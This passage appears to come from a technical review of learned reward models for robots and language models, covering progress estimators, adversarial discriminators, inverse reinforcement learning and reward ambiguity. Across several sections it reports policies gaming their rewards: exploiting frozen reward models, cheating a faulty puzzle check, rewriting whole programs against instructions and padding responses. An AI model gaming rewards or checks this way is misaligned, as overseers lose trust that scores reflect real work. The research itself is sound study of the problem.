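The model doesn't predict these values directly. It compares two states and estimates how much of the available distance separates them. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 covers half of what remains and scores 0.5. Falling from 0.5 to −0.5 covers 1 of the 1.5 units down to −1 and scores about −0.67. During practice, the model compares the current state with the start, with a picture of the finished task and with the previous state. Averaging the three resulting estimates gives the current progress Φ, and the agent receives

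r = task reward + γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

This is reward shaping, as in Fu and colleagues' experiments in simulated houses. Under the usual conditions, errors in the learned progress estimates can slow the agent down but cannot make a wrong result the best one, but the agent still needs a separate signal of success.

Xu and colleagues tested the two additions separately and together. The simulated tasks were placing a cup, placing a container on a plate and handing over a block. The real task was the repeated insertion, with 20 trials of four insertions each.

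| Reward | Simulated tasks (%) | Real insertions, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Success signal only | 85.8 | 48 |
| Plus learned progress | 72.2 | 46 |
| Plus learned progress with history | 75.1 | 67 |
| Plus learned progress with edited images | 80.6 | 50 |
| Plus learned progress with both | 86.8 | 71 |

History accounted for most of the improvement on the real robot, where identical scenes recur, and the edited images mattered more in simulation. Progress without either addition gave no benefit on the real task. The agents in the first row trained for longer than the others, with 1,000 rounds against 300 in simulation and 300 episodes against 200 on the robot. The simulated result is therefore better evidence of faster learning than of a better final policy. On the robot, the full version did better with less training, completing all four insertions in 15 of 20 trials, compared with 8 for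 the success signal alone.

### Scoring each movement

*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, August 2026) uses no progress labels and trains only on successful attempts. A frozen network turns each image into a long list of numbers, and the method represents a movement as the change in those numbers over half a second. A second network uses the instruction and the four preceding frames to predict the change that would occur if the attempt were going well. The reward depends on how closely the actual change matches the prediction.

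If u is the actual change and v the predicted one, let m be the shorter of their lengths divided by the longer. The score is

score = m cos(u, v) − 0.3 (1 − m)

where cos(u, v) is 1 if the two changes point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

| Actual change | cos(u, v) | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right direction, half as far | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
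| At right angles, right distance | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Almost none | any | about 0 | about −0.3 |
| Opposite direction, right distance | −1 | 1 | −1 |

A robot that stalls beside the cup now scores below zero, however long the attempt has lasted. Dropping an object also scores badly, because the scene changes too much or in the wrong direction. The score can recover as soon as the robot goes back for the object. The method is least reliable where experts tend to hold still, because the predicted change is then close to zero and its direction is mostly noise. The paper's guaranteed limit on how far a prediction error can shift the score also weakens as the predicted change shrinks.

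To test whether the rewards separate success from failure, the team scored 400 recordings of a real robot. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Dream2Reward reached 0.95, Robometer 0.93 and the original Robo-Dopamine (the 2025 predecessor of the model with history) 0.41, which is worse than guessing.

A model could score well on this test without telling success from failure. Of the 234 successes, 200 were human demonstrations, while the other 34 and all 166 failures came from a robot policy. A model that ranked every human demonstration above the policy's attempts, and ranked those attempts at random, would have an AUC of (200 + 34 × 0.5)/234, or 0.93. It is unclear from the scores whether either model relied on the difference between human and policy control.

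Training agents on the rewards is a harder test. In simulation, agents were trained from scratch to close a drawer and a microwave, using rewards from either Dream2Reward or the original Robo-Dopamine. Dream2Reward's agents came close to full success on both tasks, while Robo-Dopamine's solved neither, even though the reward they collected often rose during training. On the microwave task, the 20% of Robo-Dopamine's saved policies with the highest reward succeeded only 0.5% of the time, compared with 100% for Dream2Reward. Robo-Dopamine's agents were exploiting the reward model, as Ibarz and colleagues found agents did with frozen reward models in Atari games.

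In a real-robot experiment, the team used each reward model to score the same 50 demonstrations and 50 policy attempts for each of four tasks, including opening a bag and putting a package inside. A second network learned from the scores which movements were promising and steered a cloned policy towards them. Over 200 trials, the cloned policy alone succeeded 17% of the time. Steering raised this to 22.5% with Robo-Dopamine's scores, 28% with Robometer's and 34.5% with Dream2Reward's. Dream2Reward's gain over cloning alone is too large to be chance. Its lead over Robometer, 69 successes to 56, could be chance, although it did better on all four tasks.

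### Does the reward describe the task or the demonstration?

In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) argue against basing rewards on similarity to demonstrations or on the order of frames. They say such a reward describes one solution rather than the task, and is undefined in states that no demonstration covers. In their example, an expert program for closing a simulated drawer first moves the gripper away from it, so a reward based on frame order would teach an agent to back away before closing the drawer.

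The paper's own model learns from hand-written rewards. A simulator records states reached by expert programs and by random movement in 24 tasks, along with the reward that a programmer's formula gives each state. A small network then learns to rank pairs of states as the formulas do, using only two camera images and the instruction. This gives it direct information about the value of bad states, but someone still has to write the formulas, which learning from examples was meant to avoid. Unlike the formulas, the learned model needs only cameras, so it can run where the exact positions of objects are unknown.

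Krack and colleagues' reward model ordered states much less accurately in random attempts than in expert ones, even though it had trained on both. They attribute this to the small differences in reward within a random attempt, and note that an agent learning from scratch starts in these states. The model also transferred only partly from opening a drawer to closing one, with a rank correlation of 0.72 on expert attempts, compared with 0.94 on familiar tasks. Like Xu and colleagues, Krack and colleagues trained agents by adding the model's output to a success signal as reward shaping.

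The other systems' results support the claim that rewards are undefined away from the demonstrations, at least when the rewards are learned only from the order of frames. ReWiND trained without rewound videos and Robometer trained without comparisons both follow successful videos well but rank failures poorly. Adding artificial failures, recorded failures or predicted movements reduces the problem, so it isn't inherent in learning from demonstrations, but each remedy covers only some failures. The Robometer team expects its model to miss rare or subtle failures, and to miss failures that depend on contact forces until they become visible. ReWiND gave poor scores to a successful demonstration in which a robot passed a sponge from one arm to the other and scrubbed a plate, probably because its large public dataset contained no two-armed robots.

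Most of the agents also started with a policy trained on demonstrations, so they seldom strayed far from familiar states. Dream2Reward's simulated agents learned from scratch, but closing a drawer or a microwave takes little more than one push. It remains unclear whether such a reward can guide an untrained agent through a task with several stages.

There is much less evidence on the claim that these rewards favour one solution. The main experiments vary the wording of instructions, the appearance of the scene and the quality of the attempt, but they don't compare two equally good ways of doing the same task. In Robo-Dopamine 2.0, for instance, the valid edits change how the scene looks but not the expert's movements.

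Dream2Reward may be especially prone to this problem. Its predictor could produce several possible futures, but Dream2Reward fixes the random input so that each situation yields only one. If experts pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, the model predicts one side and gives a low score for starting towards the other. Once the robot has started along one side, the recent frames may correct the prediction. A progress model is less likely to penalise either route, because both bring the robot to the same later stages, but it can still penalise a route that no expert took.

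### Do better benchmark scores mean better policies?

The survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues distinguishes three things that benchmarks for reward models measure. These are whether scores reflect progress, whether they generalize to new tasks, robots and camera angles, and whether they help a robot learn. Doing well on one doesn't guarantee doing well on the others. A reward can improve a policy without measuring progress accurately, and an accurate estimate of progress can be too noisy, sparse or slow to compute for use in control.

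The most common test of progress estimates is whether they agree with time order in successful videos. It is also the least informative, because a model that ignored the robot and output the fraction of time elapsed (t/T) would get a perfect score. Robometer's three versions score between 0.93 and 0.95 on this test, although their scores for ranking attempts differ by a factor of two. In Robo-Dopamine 2.0, adding history raised average agreement with time order only from 0.967 to 0.986, but it raised the number of successful insertions on the real robot from 50 to 71.

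Tests that include failed attempts better reflect what an agent needs from a reward model. The full version of Robometer ranked attempts best, and agents trained with it learned faster in two simulated tasks than agents trained with the reduced versions. ReWiND was also the best of its group at both ranking attempts and training policies.

In a counterexample from the same experiments, Video-Language Critic trained better policies than a fine-tuned version of LIV, a model that matches images to language, even though it ranked attempts less accurately. Before training any policies, Zhang, Luo and colleagues measured how well each earlier model ordered failed, nearly successful and successful attempts. LIV had a rank correlation of 0.47, while Video-Language Critic had −0.18, slightly worse than random. Video-Language Critic's scores had matched time order better in successful demonstrations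 (0.62 against 0.55), which may have mattered more for policies that already behaved sensibly. The ranking test also used only two attempts of each kind per task.

The original Robo-Dopamine's scores separated successes from failures worse than guessing would. Policies guided by those scores still did slightly better than behavior cloning, with 45 successes against 34 in 200 trials, though the difference could be due to chance. In simulation, where an agent could search freely for high scores, the same model failed completely. A policy has fewer opportunities to exploit a reward when it learns from a fixed set of recordings, so a reward model that does no harm in that setting may still be unsafe for training by trial and error.

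Policy results are also ambiguous because, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues point out, they depend on exploration, the design of the policy, how the scene is reset and the physics of the task, as well as the rewards. In Robometer's comparison with RoboReward on the real robot, each model supplied the rewards, decided when an attempt was over and moved the robot on to the second stage. The difference in success therefore reflects both the quality of the step-by-step rewards and the accuracy of the success detection, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

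## Rewards from expert answers for language models

Language models can learn from the same kind of reward that robots do. The prompt is the instruction, the response is the behaviour, and an expert's answer is a demonstration. Developers normally use such answers for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce them. Several recent methods instead train a reward model to recognise expert answers, then train the language model using its scores as the reward.

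### From fine-tuning to a learned reward

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The probability of a response y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) π(y₂ | x, y₁) π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) …

Supervised fine-tuning maximises the average logarithm of this probability over the expert's answers, so it is behavioural cloning with tokens as actions. A tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, sets out how a reward can be fitted to the same answers. It assumes that the expert chooses responses with probability

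π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is a reference model, usually the language model before this stage of training, and β controls how far the reward can move the policy from it. LC-RL used the same maximum-entropy formula, but with a uniform distribution in place of π_ref. The task is to find the reward r that makes the expert's answers most probable.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, work out the gradient:

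gradient = (1/β) × (average of ∇r over expert answers − average of ∇r over the policy's answers)

LC-RL needed a map of each house to compute the second average, but for a language model, it can be estimated by sampling answers. As in GAIL, training then alternates between the reward model and the policy. The reward model acts as a discriminator, learning to distinguish the policy's latest answers from the expert's. The policy learns to raise the reward model's score for its answers, with a penalty for moving far from the reference model.

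Most of the systems described here train the policy with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. False negatives remain a risk, but the policy can already produce competent text when training begins, so it doesn't have the Playroom agent's problem of behaving nothing like an expert.

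### An explicit reward over eight features

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, used a reward simple enough to inspect. Their method, PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), reduces each response to eight numbers. Two are helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, five describe the mix of topics, and one is the length. A logistic classifier uses these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products to estimate D, the probability that the response came from the expert. The policy's reward is log D. The classifier has only 44 weights and a constant, so a developer can see how each feature affects the score.

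The expert was GPT-5.1, which wrote 4,000 responses to prompts from a public dialogue dataset, half for adults and half for children. Wiliński and colleagues trained one three-billion-parameter policy for both audiences, with a separate reward for each. A different language model then compared the trained policy's responses with those of the original model. The table shows how often the trained policy won, leaving out ties.

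| Training | Starting from the original model (%) | Starting from the fine-tuned model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 79.0 | – |
| DPO | 46.9 | 82.0 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness as the reward | 72.4 | 73.8 |
| PARED | 72.1 | 85.8 |

DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. In each pair here, the expert's answer was preferred to the policy's. PARED did worse than fine-tuning when used instead of it, but improved the fine-tuned policy when used afterwards. PARED also did better than DPO, though the difference could be due to chance. Rewarding the fine-tuned policy directly for the two quality scores made it worse, which suggests that the classifier had learned something useful about how the expert balanced the features.

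With only 500 demonstrations, PARED beat fine-tuning even when it started from the original model (64.6% against 57.9%). It did so again on another set of prompts, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the expert (71.7% against 56.1%). On a Gemma model, PARED raised the fine-tuned policy's win rate from 50.1% to 61.8%, but using the two quality scores directly as the reward raised it to 75.9%.

### Judging whole answers

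Eight features are too few to judge a mathematical solution or a poem. In RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), Cai and colleagues used one full language model as both the policy and the discriminator. The policy reasons about a question and then answers it. The discriminator is given the question with one expert answer and one policy answer, reasons about them, and either selects one as the expert's or outputs "tie". The discriminator receives a reward of 1 if it selects the expert's answer, and the policy receives 1 if the discriminator selects the policy's answer instead. Each receives a fixed partial reward for a tie.

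Letting the discriminator declare a tie becomes useful once the policy is good. If the discriminator must choose between two equally good answers, the policy's reward is 0 or 1 at random, and the policy learns nothing from it. In one of the best settings for mathematics, the discriminator received a reward of 0.55 for a tie. Outputting "tie" then gives the discriminator a higher expected reward than guessing whenever its chance of guessing correctly is below 55%, and the policy gets a steady reward instead of noise.

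Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks: Countdown, in which the model has to combine four numbers to make 24; DeepMath, a collection of general mathematics problems; and poetry writing, in which GPT-5 compared the model's poems with the expert's. The policy had 1.5 billion parameters for Countdown and seven billion for the other two.

| Training | Countdown (% correct) | DeepMath (% correct) | Poetry (% wins over the expert) |
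|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning with added reasoning | 12.5 | 48.6 | 5.1 |
| Reward for making the expert's answer likely | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Hand-written reward | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

The hand-written reward is a program that checks the answer, so it can't be used for poetry. RARO performed almost as well as the hand-written reward on Countdown, but not on DeepMath. It also needed more training on Countdown, because the discriminator has to learn to tell the answers apart before its scores are useful.

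In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) closed the remaining gap on some tasks by using a separate discriminator, which can be much larger than the policy. Their method, reinforced adversarial learning (RAL), gives the discriminator one answer at a time, and the discriminator outputs a single token, A for an expert answer or B for a generated one. The probability of A is the policy's only reward. The discriminator isn't given the policy's reasoning, because the expert answers come without any and the reasoning would reveal which answers were generated.

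Three tasks had answers that a program could check, which made it possible to measure what the policy had learned from the discriminator. One was multiplying four-digit numbers. Another, Countdown-Code, required writing an arithmetic expression in a Python file. The third was converting a molecule from SMILES, a text notation, into its chemical formula. For example, ethanol is written CCO in SMILES and C₂H₆O as a formula.

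| Training | Multiplication (%) | Countdown-Code (%) | Chemical formulas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.5 | 44.9 | 94.5 |
| Hand-written reward | 93.8 | 85.8 | 67.9 |
| RAL, smaller discriminator | 86.1 | 71.8 | 77.3 |
| RAL, larger discriminator | 94.9 | 87.8 | 81.6 |

The larger discriminator had 4 billion parameters for multiplication and 32 billion for the other tasks. Its small leads over the hand-written reward on multiplication and Countdown-Code are within the margin of error, and RAL trained for longer. Its lead on chemical formulas is too large to be due to chance.

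A learned reward can beat an exact one because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of answers. If a policy gives four wrong answers to 1,234 × 5,678, an exact check scores them all 0 and the policy learns nothing. A discriminator can give a higher score to 7,006,642, which is one digit off, than to 12. Bou and colleagues found that answers closer to the truth tended to score higher, especially with larger discriminators. This partial credit matters most when a policy starts weak, as it did on chemical formulas.

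They then trained a 32-billion-parameter policy to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health from the title alone. Evaluators saw a real abstract beside a generated one and tried to tell which was generated. Biomedical researchers chose wrongly 55% of the time for RAL, compared with 44% for the policy before training and 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of three frontier models. Five language models serving as evaluators chose wrongly 35% of the time for RAL and at most 4% of the time for the others. The test measures how realistic an abstract looks, not whether its science is sound. The policy had no research results to work from, so any preliminary findings in its abstracts were invented.

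### Rewards for steps and turns

*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) learns a reward for every token, because a single score for a long solution doesn't show which steps were good. Its expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote four worked solutions to each of 7,000 mathematics and 7,000 coding problems.

The gradient for the reward model calls for samples from the best policy under the current reward, but training only has the current policy. rePIRL corrects for the difference by giving each sampled solution τ the weight

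w = exp(r(τ)) / π(τ)

If two solutions have the same reward but the policy writes one of them half as often, that one counts twice.

In the main experiments, a program supplemented the expert solutions by checking each final answer, and correctness had 10 or 20 times the weight of the token rewards in the policy's total reward. When the program marked the policy's solution correct, the reward model trained on it as a positive example alongside the expert's, so only failures remained as negatives. Like the oracle filtering of Żołna and colleagues, this removes false negatives, but it also lets the reward model learn from the successes. Wu and colleagues found that this approach made training more stable.

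The table shows average accuracy for a four-billion-parameter model on five mathematics benchmarks and two coding benchmarks.

| Training | Mathematics (%) | Coding (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| Behavioural cloning | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| Correctness reward | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| Cloning, then correctness reward | 34.7 | 35.3 |
| rePIRL | 41.6 | 39.8 |

Most of rePIRL's lead over cloning in mathematics comes from the correctness reward. The token rewards added 3.2 points in mathematics and 4.3 in coding. When Wu and colleagues removed correctness from the policy's reward, leaving only the token rewards, a three-billion-parameter model still improved by 13.6% on one mathematics benchmark.

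*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) introduces InversePRM, a method for agents that act over many turns, and tests it in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The agent has 30 turns to carry out an instruction such as "heat mug and put it in cabinet". On each turn it types a command like "go to shelf 1" and reads what happens.

InversePRM's reward model, Q(s, a), estimates the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. The reward for that turn alone is

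r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action the policy would take there. If Q is 5 for picking up the mug and 4 for the next action, then picking up the mug is worth 1, ignoring discounting. Training treats this difference as a discriminator's score, raising it on the expert's turns and lowering it on turns from every earlier version of the policy. The policy then trains on Q itself, which gives an early action credit for what it makes possible later.

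The expert, an eight-billion-parameter model, supplied 10,000 demonstrations. After supervised fine-tuning on these demonstrations, a three-billion-parameter policy succeeded on 63.4% of 134 unfamiliar tasks. InversePRM reached 82.8% after one round of training and 86.6% after two, while the expert reached 91.0%. A similar method that learned from the game's own success signal instead of the demonstrations reached 73.9% after one round and 85.8% after two. The demonstrations therefore made learning faster but hardly changed the success rate after two rounds.

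### Why a reward could beat the answers behind it

The expert answers used to learn these rewards could have trained the policy directly, so it isn't obvious why learning a reward model first should help. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) states this objection using the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that no calculation on a set of data can add information about its source. A reward model fitted to expert answers therefore can't contain more information about the expert than the answers do, and scoring new samples with it doesn't add any.

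In one case, they proved that the detour achieves nothing at all. Suppose the reward is the policy's own log probability. The adversarial update then raises log π on the expert's answers and lowers it on the policy's samples. But the second part averages to zero:

Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

For example, suppose a policy gives answer A with probability 0.8 and answer B with probability 0.2. 80% of the time, the sample is A, and pushing it down lowers the network's raw score for A by 0.2. The other 20% of the time, the sample is B, and pushing it down raises A's score by 0.8. These effects cancel on average, leaving ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Using the policy's own samples as negatives is therefore not enough to give an advantage over it.

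The usual reply to this objection is that practice can correct for distribution shift by teaching a policy to recover from its own mistakes. Choudhury explains InversePRM's lead over fine-tuning this way, and the explanation is plausible in ALFWorld, where an agent that has gone to the wrong shelf can go to another one. The objection is also weaker there because practice gives the agent new information about the game, though not about the expert.

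Swamy and colleagues doubt that this reply works for ordinary text, since a model that can only add tokens cannot take back a mistake. Models that reason before answering are an exception. On Countdown, RARO's policy learned to try a combination, note that the result was "too high" and try another, which the fine-tuned model did not do.

Their explanation is that judging a result is often easier than producing it, as in Fu and colleagues' example of the fruit bowl, and that a simpler function usually takes fewer examples to learn. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are best for some simple reward, rather than all policies. The data processing inequality still holds because the examples already contained the information, but direct training would need more examples to extract it.

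Swamy and colleagues tested this on summarisation, using human preferences between summaries rather than demonstrations. They trained one policy directly on the preferences. For the other, they fitted a reward model to the preferences and trained the policy on its own summaries, ranked by the reward model. Both policies used the same starting model, data and training algorithm. The second policy scored 10 to 12 points higher, whether they used all the data or only part of it. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly improved it, which counts against the idea that extra samples help by themselves.

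They then made writing a summary about as easy as judging one. When the summaries were two words long, the advantage shrank to about one point. When the score was word overlap with a hidden reference summary, the advantage disappeared. A reward model would need the information in the reference to predict that score, and any model with that information could reproduce the reference. Both results fit the explanation, which did better in their tests than the five alternatives they considered.

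The experiments with expert answers only partly fit the idea that learned rewards help more when checking an answer is easier than writing one. Checking a chemical formula means counting the atoms, which is about as much work as writing the formula, and fine-tuning beat RAL on that task. But Cai and colleagues note that checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem, and RARO still beat fine-tuning by 15 points there.

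A simpler explanation for much of that lead may be that the expert answers leave out the reasoning. Fine-tuning on the answers alone trains a model to write the product of two four-digit numbers without working it out first, which almost no model of that size can do. With an adversarial reward, the policy can reason first and receives reward for any reasoning that ends in an expert-like answer. Fine-tuning could in principle do the same, but it would have to add up the probability of the answer over every possible line of reasoning.

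On DeepMath, plain fine-tuning on expert answers scored 42.3%, two methods that used the same answers but let the model reason scored 48.6% and 49.3%, and RARO scored 57.5%. Reasoning could therefore account for about half of RARO's lead over plain fine-tuning, leaving about eight points for the adversarial reward. This is the cleanest of the comparisons because RARO uses the same model as discriminator and policy, and it gets no outside information about which answers are correct.

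In the other experiments, the reward was based on more than the expert's answers. PARED's quality scores came from a 27-billion-parameter model. RAL's larger discriminators had learned arithmetic and chemistry in earlier training. rePIRL used a program to check final answers, but it still beat cloning followed by a correctness reward, which used both expert answers and the same kind of check, by 6.9 points in mathematics.

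### When the discriminator recognises style

In text, a discriminator can rely on incidental differences such as length and wording, which are often easier to detect than a mistake. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, found this with a seven-billion-parameter model that learned to fix bugs from 22,000 human corrections. When the discriminator's score was the only reward, the policy learned to make small edits, as people do, but did not fix more bugs. An edit's size is easier to judge from the text than its correctness. A policy rewarded only for passing tests fixed more bugs, but it did so by rewriting whole programs, despite instructions in the prompt not to.

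Their method, VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), multiplies the two signals:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) × D

This raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping edits close in size to human ones. Using D rather than log D as the reward matters because log D would give a correct fix with D = 0.3 a reward of −1.2, which is worse than the 0 for a fix that fails. Since incorrect answers get no reward, the discriminator only needs to compare the policy's correct answers with the expert's, and can specialise in style.

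The drawback is that VARL needs the hand-written check that a learned reward was meant to replace, though it can work with a faulty one. In a number puzzle whose check the policy could cheat, training on the check alone taught the policy to do so. Training with VARL raised the share of puzzles the policy actually solved from 20% to 60%, with little cheating.

Another remedy is to restrict what the discriminator reads. VARL's discriminator for short stories received a compressed description of each story instead of the full text. PARED is stricter and uses only eight features, but the policy could still exploit one of them because the first classifier scored longer responses as more expert-like. When Wiliński and colleagues froze that classifier and trained the fine-tuned policy on it, the policy's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the expert's averaged 532. By the end,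 an expert's response outscored the policy's only 7.6% of the time, yet the policy's win rate over the original model had fallen from 79.0% to 58.1%.

Refitting the classifier during training kept responses near 648 tokens and gave the 85.8% win rate reported above. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, even with a frozen classifier (83.7%). It also let PARED beat fine-tuning from the original model, with a win rate of 84.6%. The readable weights showed which feature the policy was exploiting. With a large network as the discriminator, a developer would have to find the shortcut by reading the responses.

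Bou and colleagues are more optimistic about shortcuts. They argue that once the policy matches the expert's length and format, the discriminator can no longer use these to tell the two apart and has to find deeper differences. This resembles the curriculum that Bahdanau and colleagues suggested for AGILE, and it works only if the discriminator keeps learning. In one experiment, the expert examples were abstracts of biomedical papers, but the prompt did not mention the field. When the discriminator was a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5, the policy's reward rose steadily, yet 125 of its last 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. When the discriminator trained alongside the policy, the policy moved to biomedical topics and its abstracts stayed varied.

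RAL's best results are weak evidence that training teaches more than style in general, because the answers were numbers and formulas, which leave little room for style. The size of the discriminator also matters. On Countdown-Code, policies trained with smaller discriminators stopped improving or got worse. The bug-fixing discriminator was only as large as its policy, so a larger one might have learned to recognise working code.

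Continued training can also make the policy cycle through a fixed set of tricks. Cai and colleagues saw it return to an old trick once the discriminator no longer detected it. They therefore drew half of the discriminator's training pairs from all the policy's past answers. Without these past answers, accuracy on DeepMath with a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with fine-tuning. InversePRM also keeps old behaviour among its negative examples, as does RAL for grant abstracts. RARO's poetry scores still rose and fell repeatedly during training, but trended upward overall.

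## What expert examples leave undetermined about the reward

A discriminator that rewards an expert's style instead of correct answers may still separate the expert's answers perfectly from the policy's, in which case its training data contain no evidence of the error. Every method that fits a reward to expert examples has this problem, because many rewards fit the examples equally well and some would teach an agent the wrong behavior.

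### Several rewards for one behaviour

In the simplest case, every step earns a reward of 0, so all policies have the same return and anything an expert does is optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. They proposed choosing the reward that most clearly separates the expert's policy from worse ones. They also used a penalty that favours rewards of zero in all but a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. These rules select one reward, but the demonstrations fit the others equally well.

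Maximum-entropy IRL has a better reason for ruling out constant rewards. A constant reward would make all trajectories equally likely, which contradicts an expert who goes to the kitchen every time. But the method cannot rule out reward shaping, the added term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) that Fu and colleagues used to help agents learn in simulated houses. Shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so a reward inferred from behaviour remains ambiguous. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping, rescaling the reward and adding a constant are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy in every environment.

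Suppose, for example, that a corridor has three cells: a door, a middle cell and a cup. The agent can wait or move to a neighbouring cell, and the discount factor is 0.5. The simple reward is 1 for every step that ends at the cup. The shaped reward uses Φ = −4 in the middle cell and Φ = 0 elsewhere.

| Move | Simple reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait at the door | 0 | 0 |
| Door to middle | 0 | −2 |
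| Middle to door | 0 | 4 |
| Wait in the middle | 0 | 2 |
| Middle to cup | 1 | 5 |
| Cup to middle | 0 | −2 |
| Wait at the cup | 1 | 1 |

The shaped reward looks like a description of some other task, since it pays the agent for loitering in the middle and for going back to the door. Yet the best policy is the same. Starting from the middle, going to the cup and staying there returns 2 under the simple reward and 6 under the shaped one. Waiting in the middle forever returns 0 and 4. The difference is 4 both times because the shaping terms cancel along any route:

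(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every route from the same starting cell therefore gains the same amount. No recording of an expert in this corridor can distinguish the two rewards, and a planner would rank the routes from any given cell the same way under either. An agent learning by trial and error may still find one much harder to learn from than the other, as Fu and colleagues' DQN agents did with noisy rewards.

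### When the ambiguity starts to matter

Suppose someone now trains a new agent on the shaped reward with a discount factor of 0.9, so that it looks further ahead. Waiting in the middle returns 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, while going to the cup and staying there returns 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. The agent therefore waits in the middle, one cell short of the cup. Under the simple reward, it would still go to the cup.

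With the new discount factor γ′, the shaped reward works like the simple reward plus (γ − γ′)Φ(s′). In the corridor, that adds 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for each step ending in the middle, which is more than the reward for the cup. If Φ is larger in magnitude, a smaller change in the discount factor can have the same harmful effect. For example, with a Φ of −200 in the middle cell, raising the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.51 adds 2 for each of these steps.

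Rewards that fit the same expert examples can also favor different actions after the environment's dynamics change, if the reward depends on an action's outcome. Suppose a robot's grasp succeeds half the time. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure averages 0.5, and so does a reward of 0 for success and 1 for failure, so an expert's decision to try the grasp fits both. If a new gripper succeeds 90% of the time, the averages become 0.9 and 0.1, and grasping may be worthwhile under the first reward but not the second.

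Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that these examples are typical of a general problem. They considered the three usual models of an expert: one who acts optimally, one who chooses better actions more often (Boltzmann-rational), and the maximum-causal-entropy expert that LC-RL assumes. Under all three, if the dynamics or the discount factor change even slightly, unlimited demonstrations cannot guarantee that the learned reward has the right optimal policy. This holds provided that the agent's actions affect what happens.

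The proof allows any reward function, so restricting the candidates can help. AIRL keeps only the part of the reward that depends on the state, which works if the true reward depends only on the state. More varied demonstrations also help. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that demonstrations from noisy experts can resolve the ambiguity if they cover two discount factors or sufficiently different environments. In the corridor, watching an expert with a discount factor of 0.9 walk to the cup would be enough to reject the shaped reward.

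### What the model of the expert has to assume

Inferring a reward also requires an assumption about the expert's mistakes. Suppose people asked to put a cup on a plate tend to let go too early, so the cup lands on the rim. A method that assumes perfect experts will infer that the rim is the goal. A method that assumes random slips will infer the same goal if most of the recordings end with the cup on the rim, because random slips would have scattered the cup around the middle of the plate.

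Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a method could avoid such assumptions by learning the mistakes and the reward together. They describe a person as a pair: a reward R, and a planner p that turns rewards into behaviour, with all the person's skill and biases built into p. An observer learns only the resulting policy, p(R). For someone carrying a cup to a plate, at least four pairs fit:

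- The person wants the cup on the plate and plans sensibly.
- The person wants the opposite and always chooses the worst action for getting it.
- The person wants nothing and would behave this way whatever the reward.
- The person wants each movement for its own sake and never looks ahead.

All four pairs predict the same action in every situation, so watching the person in more environments doesn't help, although it did with shaping. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner barely lengthens the description. The last two pairs take little more to describe than the policy itself, whereas a realistic account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect a preference for simplicity to favour the wrong pairs. They conclude that a method needs "normative assumptions"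 about what people want or what counts as acting sensibly, which observation alone cannot supply.

Behaviour alone does not determine the reward, but systems that learn to follow instructions have more information. Someone paired each example with an instruction and judged it good enough to imitate. That judgement is a normative assumption, and it rules out the possibility that the expert wanted the opposite of what the example shows. The learned reward can be no better than that judgement. If a recording labelled as a success shows a cup on the rim, the method cannot independently detect that the label is too generous.

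### How wrong the model of the expert can be

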